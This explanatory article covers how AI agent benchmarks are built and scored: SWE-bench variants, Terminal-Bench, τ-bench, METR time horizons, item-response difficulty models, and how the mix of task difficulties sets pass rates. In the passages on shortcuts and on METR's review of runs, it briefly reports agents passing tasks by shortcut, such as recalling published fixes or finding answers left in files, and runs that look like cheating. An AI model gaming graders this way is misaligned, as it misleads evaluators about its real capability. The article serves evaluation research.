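# Test set design and difficulty coverage in evaluating AI agents

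## What a benchmark score estimates

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an airline's booking system, to act over many steps instead of giving a single answer. Developers and researchers judge agents mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method, usually a program, for checking whether the agent completed each one. The result is usually one percentage, which readers take as a measure of a much broader ability, such as software engineering or customer service. Whether that interpretation is sound depends on which tasks the designers included as well as on what the agent can do.

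### One task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, as an example of a well-made agent task. The function `kernS` crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value, and a user reported the crash on GitHub.

The agent receives the text of the bug report as its instructions and a copy of SymPy's code as its environment. It works through tool calls, in which the model writes a command and the surrounding software executes it and returns the output. In one run, the agent might search the code for `kernS`, open the file, reproduce the crash, change a few lines, try the example again and stop. The run leaves an end state, in this case the edited code.

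A grading program then runs tests that the agent never saw, taken from the human developers' fix. Some of these tests failed before that fix and passed after it (FAIL_TO_PASS tests). For `kernS`, the key line checks that the function now turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression. Others passed both before and after (PASS_TO_PASS tests), and they detect edits that fix this bug but break something else. The agent succeeds if every test passes, regardless of how it reached its solution or how tidy the code is.

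### The basic terms

A *task* is one such item, consisting of instructions, an environment to act in, and a *grader*, which is the program, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded. The *test set* is all the tasks in the benchmark. A *task family* is a group of tasks built from one template or environment, and its members are *variants*. For example, twenty requests to change a flight, with different passengers and dates, would be twenty variants in one family. A *difficulty level* is a band of tasks of similar difficulty. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's annotators estimated how long a developer would need for each fix. They put 196 of the 500 tasks under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour.

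The *target domain* is all the work on which the score is meant to estimate performance. *Coverage* is how fully the test set spans the kinds and difficulty levels of tasks in that domain.

The *pass rate* is the share of tasks, or of runs, that the grader marks as successes. An agent that solves 21 of 36 tasks has a pass rate of 58.3%. The pass rate measures a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, its prompts and a limit on steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, describes a Terminal-Bench score as the percentage of problems that a model solved with a specific agent tool. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

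### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified, the source of the SymPy example, contains 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it with the creators of the original SWE-bench in August 2024, after professional developers screened the tasks for fairness. It became the standard measure of coding agents until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported growing contamination (test tasks or their solutions appearing in models' training data) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

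*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collected 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories, including tasks that might take a professional hours or days. The 731 public tasks span Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Pass rates on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark as a replacement.

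Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents work at a computer's command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks from software engineering, security, scientific computing and other fields. Each task has its own environment, tests and human-written solution. Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the earlier tasks with 74 new, harder ones, on which the best agents first scored about 34%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired some tasks, revised time and memory limits, and dropped saturated tasks, meaning those that no longer distinguished between the best agents.

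τ-bench puts the agent in the role of a customer service representative who must look up and change records while talking to a simulated customer. The grader compares the final state of the database with a target state, so any route to the right records counts. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor, the customer can also use tools and change things, and the settings are airline, retail and telecom. τ-Bench Verified corrected dozens of invalid tasks in the original, while Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, generated a harder and more varied extension of τ²-Bench, called τ^c-Bench.

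METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a suite of mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It uses the suite to estimate an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a curve fitted to the agent's results gives a 50% chance of success. The suite had 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and 228 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

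### An average over tasks that someone chose

A pass rate is an average, and the designers fixed what it averages over. Write p(t) for the agent's chance of success on tasks of type t, w(t) for the share of the target domain that such tasks make up, and q(t) for their share of the test set. The quantity people want is the agent's success rate across the domain:

Σ w(t) · p(t)

The quantity a benchmark delivers, apart from chance, is

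Σ q(t) · p(t)

The two match if the test set has the same mix of task types as the domain. They also match if the over-represented types are no easier or harder for this agent than the rest, though nobody can count on that.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of Python tasks and 50% of tasks in other languages, and half the tasks in the domain are in Python. Its true success rate is 65%, but on a test set that is four-fifths Python it would score 74%. The designers can correct this estimate by computing the two success rates separately and weighting them equally. If the test set is all Python, like SWE-bench Verified, the agent would score 80%, and reweighting couldn't correct the estimate because there are no results from other languages.

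Gaps of the second kind can be large. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Most of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Reweighting also requires knowing w(t), and for most agent benchmarks nobody has specified the domain, let alone measured its make-up. METR had this problem when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks without rigid selection criteria. The estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new task mix and to chance, and concluded that it needed to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure.

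SWE-bench Pro allows a more direct comparison because it has both a public subset and a private subset of commercial code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. The order of the two models therefore depends on the subset. Scale AI considers the private result the more realistic measure of generalisation, which may be right. However, scores could have dropped because the commercial code is harder or because the public code appeared in the training data, and the drop alone does not show which.

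### From runs to a claim about ability

A claim about an agent's ability rests on three inferences: from its runs to its success on a task, from its success on tasks to a score for the set, and from that score to the ability. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are sound.

A faulty grader can give a run the wrong verdict. One task in the original SWE-bench asks for a fix to scikit-learn, a machine learning library, in which a function ignored one of its settings. OpenAI found that the hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning in one exact wording. The bug report doesn't mention a warning, and the developers had settled the wording in a discussion the agent could not see, so an agent could repair the function and still fail. OpenAI found the opposite fault in the SWE-bench Pro audit, where some tests checked so little of the requested feature that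 incomplete fixes could pass. Researchers speak of *task validity* when only an agent with the intended ability can solve the task, and of *outcome validity* when the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved. Sometimes a run fails through no fault of the agent or the grader, because the designers set a time or memory limit too low.

A score also depends on chance, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR therefore runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra runs make the estimate more precise only for the tasks with mixed results, and they don't show whether the test set contains the right tasks.

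A benchmark score can be a poor estimate of an agent's pass rate across a domain if the sample of tasks is skewed or too small. If tasks were independent draws from the domain, the standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks would be √(p(1−p)/n). At a pass rate of 50%, this is about 2 percentage points for the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, 5 points for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 11 points for a set of 20 tasks. A three-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better at command-line work in general.

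The formula accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn, but not for a skewed selection. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divided the 89 tasks into a development set and a test set with the same balance of easy, medium and hard tasks, so that neither was unusually easy. This is good practice, but matching the sets to each other doesn't make them representative of the work people do at a terminal. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that existing terminal tasks often differ from developers' real workflows, and that a high score may be a poor guide to performance on routine work.

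Even a correct score on a representative test set can mislead if the agent succeeded for the wrong reason. It may have remembered the published fix, or found the expected answer in a file the designers forgot to remove. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states that a score supports a claim about an ability only as long as success requires that ability. The paper audited 2,385 evaluation records from 15 agent benchmarks, and in its paired comparisons shortcuts raised scores by 0.45 to 1.00. That range shows how much a shortcut can add once an agent uses it, but not how often agents use shortcuts.

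The name of a benchmark is poor evidence of which ability it tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which either had a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on two benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", agreed about as closely as rankings on two with the same label. The labels may be close to meaningless, or the stronger models of a given year may be stronger at nearly everything, which would produce the same pattern.

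### Why agent test sets are small

Exam questions are cheap enough that a question-and-answer benchmark can have thousands. Agent tasks are expensive to write, to check and to run.

According to Keren and colleagues, creating a τ-bench task requires writing the customer's instructions, setting up the database, working out the correct sequence of tool calls, and confirming that the target state is consistent and reachable. Contributors to Terminal-Bench get an idea approved before building it, then revise the task with reviewers. Difficult tasks are scarce enough that the project promised to acknowledge anyone who got even one accepted into version 3.0.

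Checking tasks can take as much work as writing them. OpenAI hired 93 developers to examine 1,699 existing tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Three people labelled each task, and the filter removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably too strict, since a single serious objection was enough to remove a task. In the SWE-bench Pro audit two years later, five engineers reviewed every suspect task.

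*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average evaluation on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, or 70 cents to a dollar per task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project to compare agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on about 21,000 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. These sums are modest for a large AI company but a serious expense for a university group, particularly with several models and repeated runs. Labour adds to the cost. METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, partly because software breaks and partly because people review the runs that look like cheating.

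Costs rise steeply with task length, so benchmarks with the longest tasks tend to have the fewest. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, has 20 tasks, and an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens. Designers who want to know how long a task takes a person must also pay skilled people to do it. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite rated at eight hours or more, only five had a measured human time, and the other 26 relied on estimates.

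## How the difficulty of a task is measured

Designers of a test set need a difficulty value for each task to tell whether the set leans towards easy ones. They can time people doing the task, check which agents solved it, or predict its difficulty from its text, solution and tests. They can also rely on a feature they control, such as the number of files a fix has to change. These methods need different data and don't always identify the same tasks as hard.

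### Human effort

The time people take to complete a task is the easiest measure of difficulty to interpret. METR has software engineers attempt its tasks with the same instructions and grader as the agents. It usually collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR had no valid timing for 29% of its 228 tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

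Timing only the people who complete a task can make it look easier than it is. If most people give up, the recorded time comes from the few who happened to know the right approach and leaves out the hours everyone else spent.

Timing people is practical for short tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of game-like environments, recorded 486 members of the public making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. The attempts needed no special training and took only 428 hours in total, because the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The same number of attempts at eight-hour tasks would take about 23,000 hours of skilled work.

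Measured times also differ in what they measure. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results with human times from two sources. METR's times are for people who know the field but not the particular task. The times for Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, show how long it took for the first of many competitors to solve each puzzle. An hour in one source is therefore not equivalent to an hour in the other.

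Estimates are easier to collect than timings but coarser. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified put each fix into one of four time bands, so a 16-minute fix and a 59-minute fix get the same label. Language models can also supply estimates. On 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between a model's estimates and the average time of the five fastest solvers. Estimates can correlate well with actual times and still be wrong about the number of minutes. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 for estimates, the models put the Cybench puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to distinguish the longer time bands.

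Some designers measure difficulty by the agent's steps or running time, which the logs already contain. But a run can be long for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) contrasts an agent struggling with a problem for 30 minutes with one waiting 30 minutes for code to compile. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on research problems from 15 papers. For each agent, the problems that took more steps or time had about the same pass rates as the others.

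### The record of which agents succeeded

The share of agents that fail a task is a simple measure of its difficulty, but it is misleading when different agents attempted different tasks. A task that only weak agents have tried will look harder than it is. Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

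P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

Suppose that agents A, B and C each attempt four tasks ten times, with these numbers of successes:

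| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent C | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make these results most probable. With the average ability set to zero, the best fit gives agents A, B and C abilities of about −1, 0 and 1, and Tasks 1, 2 and 3 difficulties of about −1, 0 and 1. Agent C's ability is two units above Task 1's difficulty, so its predicted success rate is 88%, close to the nine successes in ten. Agent A's ability is two units below Task 3's difficulty, so its predicted success rate is 12%, close to the one success in ten.

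Task 4 has no best-fitting difficulty. If its difficulty were 4, the chance of thirty failures in a row would be 48%. At 6 it would be 90%, and at 8 it would be 99%, so the fit keeps improving as the difficulty rises. The results rule out low values, since at a difficulty of 2 the chance is below 1%, but they can't distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. Similarly, for a task that every agent always solves, the fit keeps improving as the difficulty falls. Fitting programs still return a number for such tasks because they usually build in a prior, which is an assumption that extreme values are rare, but how extreme the number is depends heavily on that assumption. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench puzzles that no model solved.

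The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every θ − b, and so every prediction, unchanged. Analysts usually set the zero at the average ability of the agents they tested. If an agent with an ability of 3 joins A, B and C, the average rises from 0 to 0.75. Resetting the average to zero then lowers every task's difficulty by 0.75, although the tasks haven't changed. Difficulty values from two studies can therefore be compared only if the studies share some tasks or agents.

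Using a different group of agents can change how tasks rank by difficulty. The Rasch model assumes that this ranking is the same for every agent, which is only roughly true. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics questions, difficulties fitted to 11 Qwen models agreed poorly with both the models' measured accuracy and human difficulty ratings. *RIDE* attributes this to the small number of models, though their similarity may also have contributed.

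Difficulty estimates have very little random error when there are enough test-takers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used results from 1,000 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and estimated difficulties separately from two random halves of the models. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. However, the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of family and size, so both halves contained closely related models, and a different mix of models might give different difficulties. Agent benchmarks usually have far fewer results, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even tens or hundreds of distinct models can give much less precise difficulties than a large human exam.

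Some analysts add a second number for each task, its discrimination a, and replace θ − b with a(θ − b). A high value means success rates rise steeply with ability, while a value near zero means strong and weak agents do about equally well. This makes the model more realistic but requires estimating two numbers per task instead of one from the same results.

### A fitted scale for 250 security tasks

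*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) applied the Rasch model to a new benchmark of defensive security work. Each of its 250 tasks gives the agent an open-source code repository with planted vulnerabilities. The agent is given a description of what the system does and what threats it faces, but not what the vulnerabilities are or where they are. The grader checks that the known attacks no longer work and that the software still does. Eleven agents attempted every task four times, for a total of 11,000 runs. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67.1% of its runs.

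Because every agent attempted every task equally often, ranking the agents by fitted ability gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate. The model also places the tasks on the same scale as the agents. It placed 66 tasks above the strongest agent, so it predicts that even this agent would solve each of them less than half the time. When the researchers refitted the model 300 times to resampled data, the number of such tasks was between 48 and 78 in 95% of cases. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for the top four agents and 42% for the bottom five.

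No agent solved 20 of the 250 tasks. These tasks are clearly harder than the strongest agent can handle, but the data can't show by how much. The other 46 tasks in the hard group are possible, since at least one agent solved each of them.

Some of this difficulty may be unrelated to finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The benchmark counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider refuses the request, for example because of a safety filter, so a task that often triggers such filters will look hard. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) points out that a fitted difficulty reflects whatever affects the success rate, including impossible requirements, an overly strict grader and familiarity from training. Its example is a SWE-bench Verified task whose instructions, according to an OpenAI audit, left out necessary information. Agents solved the task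 in 9% of attempts, and its fitted difficulty is in the highest tenth of the benchmark.

A single difficulty scale also hides differences between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 CWE-bench tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. Some of this is chance, since there were only four attempts per task. But the leading agent also varied by programming language and type of weakness, so the agents probably differ in which tasks are hard for them.

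### Predicting difficulty before any agent runs

Running many agents on every draft task is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict difficulty from the task's materials. Ge and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to existing results on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO (where agents must make programs run faster). They then trained a linear model to predict each task's fitted difficulty from its issue text, code repository, reference solution and tests. They represented these materials with embeddings, which are numerical summaries produced by a language model, and with a language model's ratings of 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires.

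The predictor's accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for tasks the predictor was not trained on.

| Benchmark | Same difficulty for every task | Predicted difficulty | Difficulty fitted to all results |
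|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The predictions close between 30% and 54% of the gap between knowing nothing about a task's difficulty and having all the results. How much the solution and tests help depends on the benchmark. With the language model's ratings, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.786 with the issue text alone to 0.845 with all the materials. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.799.

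Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold, and added the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

Splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part makes it possible to put several benchmarks on one scale, because leaderboards rarely list the same agents but often share some models and scaffolds. The split also predicts how a known model will do in a known scaffold that it hasn't been tested with. For such pairs, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the 0.949 and 0.935 from a fit to all the data. The split can't predict results for a new model or scaffold. Adding the two parts together may also stop working as developers train models to work with their own scaffolds.

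Predictions were much weaker for a benchmark with no results. When the researchers trained on three benchmarks and predicted the fourth, the best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, compared with about 0.91 for a fit to all the results. They describe these predictions as a coarse first estimate.

Even these figures overstate how well the predictors estimate task difficulty. AUC is calculated from pairs of one success and one failure, which often come from different agents. Stronger agents succeed more often whatever the task, so a predictor can rank many of these pairs correctly from the agents' abilities alone. Krsteski and Meyer showed that in their data a predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still reaches an AUC of 0.715. The figures of Ge and colleagues are therefore best compared with the baseline in the table's first column of results, not with 0.5, the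 AUC of random guessing.

Krsteski and Meyer tested how well predictions rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. Their data covered 415,470 outcomes from 17 benchmarks, in areas such as coding, web navigation, mathematics and office work. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.399 for new tasks from benchmarks already in the training data and 0.225 for tasks from unseen benchmarks. Predictions based only on the length of the task description scored 0.101 on the unseen benchmarks. In a comparison of four regression methods, the best one put pairs of tasks from an unseen benchmark in the right order 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

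These predictors used descriptions of the task and its environment but not the reference solution or tests, which may explain part of their weakness. Still, both studies suggest that prediction can help designers sort candidate tasks for a benchmark that already has results, but is a poor substitute for running agents on a new kind of task.

### Known design factors

Designers can also look for countable properties that make tasks hard and use them to measure difficulty. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 coding tasks, almost all in Python. A single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted each task about five times. They computed 54 properties of the reference fix, the repository and the issue text, none of which requires a language model to judge.

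These properties predicted whether the agent would solve a task at least once with an AUC of 0.863. There was only one agent, so differences in ability between agents can't have inflated this figure. The most informative properties were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. The agent also did worse in repositories with many top-level folders. The AUC was 0.846 using only properties of the fix, 0.839 using only those of the repository and 0.599 using only those of the issue text.

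Despite that last result, the text may still be informative. The text properties were mostly grammatical, such as pronouns per sentence and clause length, and ignored what the issue was about. They also mattered more for tasks of middling difficulty. At least one was among the five largest influences on the prediction for 70% of those tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest.

The repository result may be too optimistic. The dataset has about 30 tasks per repository, and the researchers assigned tasks to the training and test sets at random, so many repositories must have appeared in both. The predictor could partly have learned which repositories this agent happened to do well in. Al-Haque and Johnson also caution that repository size might matter less for an agent that searches for files differently.

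More importantly, these are correlations. A fix that touches many places may be hard because there are many places to edit, or because deep bugs tend to need such fixes. To separate these causes, designers would have to build matched tasks that differ only in the number of places to edit. Ge and colleagues suggest such experiments as future work.

Sometimes the way tasks are designed guarantees their order of difficulty. Liu and colleagues made three tasks out of each of 38 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle: submit a valid entry, beat the median entry, and win a medal. Winning a medal can't be easier than submitting a valid entry, because it requires one, but how much harder it is still has to be measured from agents' results.

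A task's size is a less reliable measure of its difficulty. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* advises against trying to make a task harder by adding more of the same work, such as more images to extract, because an agent that has worked out the method for one can repeat it for the rest.

### Whether people and agents find the same tasks hard

Human time is a useful measure of difficulty for agents only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, as they generally are in METR's tasks. Liu and colleagues fitted an IRT model with a separate discrimination parameter for each task and compared the resulting difficulties with the human times for METR's original 170 tasks. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

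They then used this line to predict how long humans would take on other benchmarks' tasks, using only agents' results. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, although R² fell to 0.45. Krsteski and Meyer also predicted human time from fitted difficulty, on 1,676 tasks with human times, and got a rank correlation of only 0.42.

The wide range of METR's tasks probably explains part of the difference. They take people from a few seconds to many hours, and almost any measure of difficulty will separate tasks that far apart. Human time can be a much poorer guide within a narrower range, even on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for agents hardly rises across the tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

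The mismatch between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for agents is larger when the task involves operating an interface. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, counted a task as hard for agents if five models averaged a partial score below 0.3. By this measure, 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. The paper attributes the second figure to the demands of seeing and operating the screen, which takes a person little time.

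*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared people with an agent on 84 tasks in text-based terminal interfaces. Their overall completion rates were similar, but their success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.57. The agent did well on five tasks that most people failed and poorly on six that most people completed. Measures of effort matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.62 between people's interaction time and the length of the agent's reasoning.

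In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) give the broadest evidence against human time as a general measure of difficulty. They had 41 language models answer realistic examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do in each occupation. People with experience of the work reported how long each example would take and rated the answers. Across all models, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without edits.

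Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%. With the slope the researchers estimated from METR's data, the same increase would lower it by about 26 points. In roughly half of the 22 job families, including legal work and healthcare support, they found no statistically significant relationship between time and success.

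Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap between METR's slope and their own. METR's suite includes very short tasks that are almost certain successes, but leaving those out barely changed its slope. Errors in the reported times would flatten the relationship, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs are often open-ended.

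This study did not test agents, however. The models wrote a single answer of at most 700 words, with all the necessary information in the prompt, and did not have to find files, use tools or recover from mistakes over many steps. Those are the parts of a long task where an agent has the most chances to fail. The format may matter more than the field of work, because even for the study's computing and mathematical jobs, the slope was only about a quarter as steep as METR's. The researchers also left out tasks on which they expected language models to save little time, which may have removed many of the hardest ones.

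The time people take to complete a task therefore seems to be a good guide to difficulty for software tasks with definite answers and a wide range of lengths, but a doubtful one elsewhere. In other fields, designers who sort tasks by human time can check the order by running a few agents of different strengths on a sample from each time band. If success rates barely fall as the tasks get longer, the bands do not reflect difficulty for agents.

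## How the mix of easy and hard tasks sets the score

Designers can write the pass rate as a weighted sum over difficulty levels, just as they can over types of task:

S = Σ w_d · p_d

Here p_d is the agent's pass rate on tasks at level d, and w_d is that level's share of the test set.

Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium tasks and 10% of hard tasks. On a test set that is 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, it scores 54 + 15 + 1 = 70%. On a set that is 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard, the same agent scores 18 + 15 + 5 = 38%. Depending on the mix, its score can be anywhere from 10%, if every task is hard, to 90%, if every task is easy.

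The mix can also decide which of two agents comes out ahead:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score on 60/30/10 mix | Score on 20/30/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 95% | 40% | 5% | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Agent Y | 80% | 55% | 25% | 67% | 45% |

If medium tasks stay at 30% of the set, Agent Y takes the lead once hard tasks make up more than about 17%. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking only if each agent is better at some difficulty level, because an agent that is ahead at every level is ahead on any mix when both agents take the same test.

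The weights also determine how much an improvement on one kind of task raises the overall score. With the 60/30/10 mix, raising an agent's success rate on hard tasks from 10% to 60% adds five points to its score. Raising its success rate on easy tasks from 90% to about 98% adds the same amount.

### SWE-bench Verified by difficulty level

The released SWE-bench Verified dataset has 194 tasks under 15 minutes (OpenAI's announcement gave 196), 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and three over four hours. An agent that solved every task under an hour and nothing longer would score 91%.

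The short tasks need only small fixes. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the human fix changes an average of five lines of code for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those under an hour, and 50 lines for those between one and four hours. But the time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the labels, and the engineers may not have known the code.

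An agent can earn a respectable total score while failing every long task. In *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026), a baseline agent solved 139 of the 500 tasks (27.8%), but none of the 45 that take over an hour. Adding a planning and memory system raised the total to 170, but only two of the 31 extra successes came from the long tasks.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results by level for 88 agents, most of which ran in the same minimal scaffold. Two of these agents have almost the same overall pass rate but very different results on the long tasks. The table combines the two longest levels.

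| | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15–60 min (261 tasks) | Over 1 hour (45 tasks) | Pass rate | Equal weight per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 78% | 51% | 80.0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 79.6% | 79% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved two more tasks than Claude Sonnet 5 overall, but Claude Sonnet 5 solved 11 more of the long tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 76% of the tasks that take one to four hours, while every other agent with an overall pass rate between 78% and 81% solved 43% to 57% of them. A gap this large would be unusual in a single comparison, but a few will appear by chance among 88 agents.

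Vals AI observes that models that do well on tasks taking 15 minutes to an hour tend to score higher overall. This is partly because these tasks make up 52% of the set.

The mix of easy and hard tasks matters less and less as an agent approaches 100% at every difficulty level. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 98% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 97% of those under an hour and 90% of those between one and four hours. Any mix of these levels would therefore give it a score of at least 90%. It may have memorised some of the solutions.

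### How test sets fill up with short tasks

The original SWE-bench was collected automatically from merged code changes that were linked to a reported issue and modified the project's tests. Brand and Denain argue that these conditions strongly favour small, isolated bugs. They cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring of existing code. OpenAI estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

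Checking the tasks for fairness shifted the mix further. OpenAI kept as many tasks over an hour as it could and filled the remaining places at random, but ended up with only 45 tasks over an hour. Its percentages imply that about 377 of the 1,699 tasks it examined were that long. Only about 12% of these passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks, probably because longer tasks have more requirements. With more requirements, the issue text is more likely to omit one, and the tests are more likely to accept only one particular solution.

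SWE-bench Verified has an easier mix of tasks than the original SWE-bench, which makes the large rise in scores harder to interpret. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, each time in the best available open-source scaffold. If the easier mix were the only cause, the pass rate within each difficulty level would have stayed the same. OpenAI found that pattern for SWE-bench Lite, but on SWE-bench Verified pass rates also rose within levels, most clearly in the two easiest. Part of the rise therefore came from removing unfair tasks that had made agents look weaker than they were.

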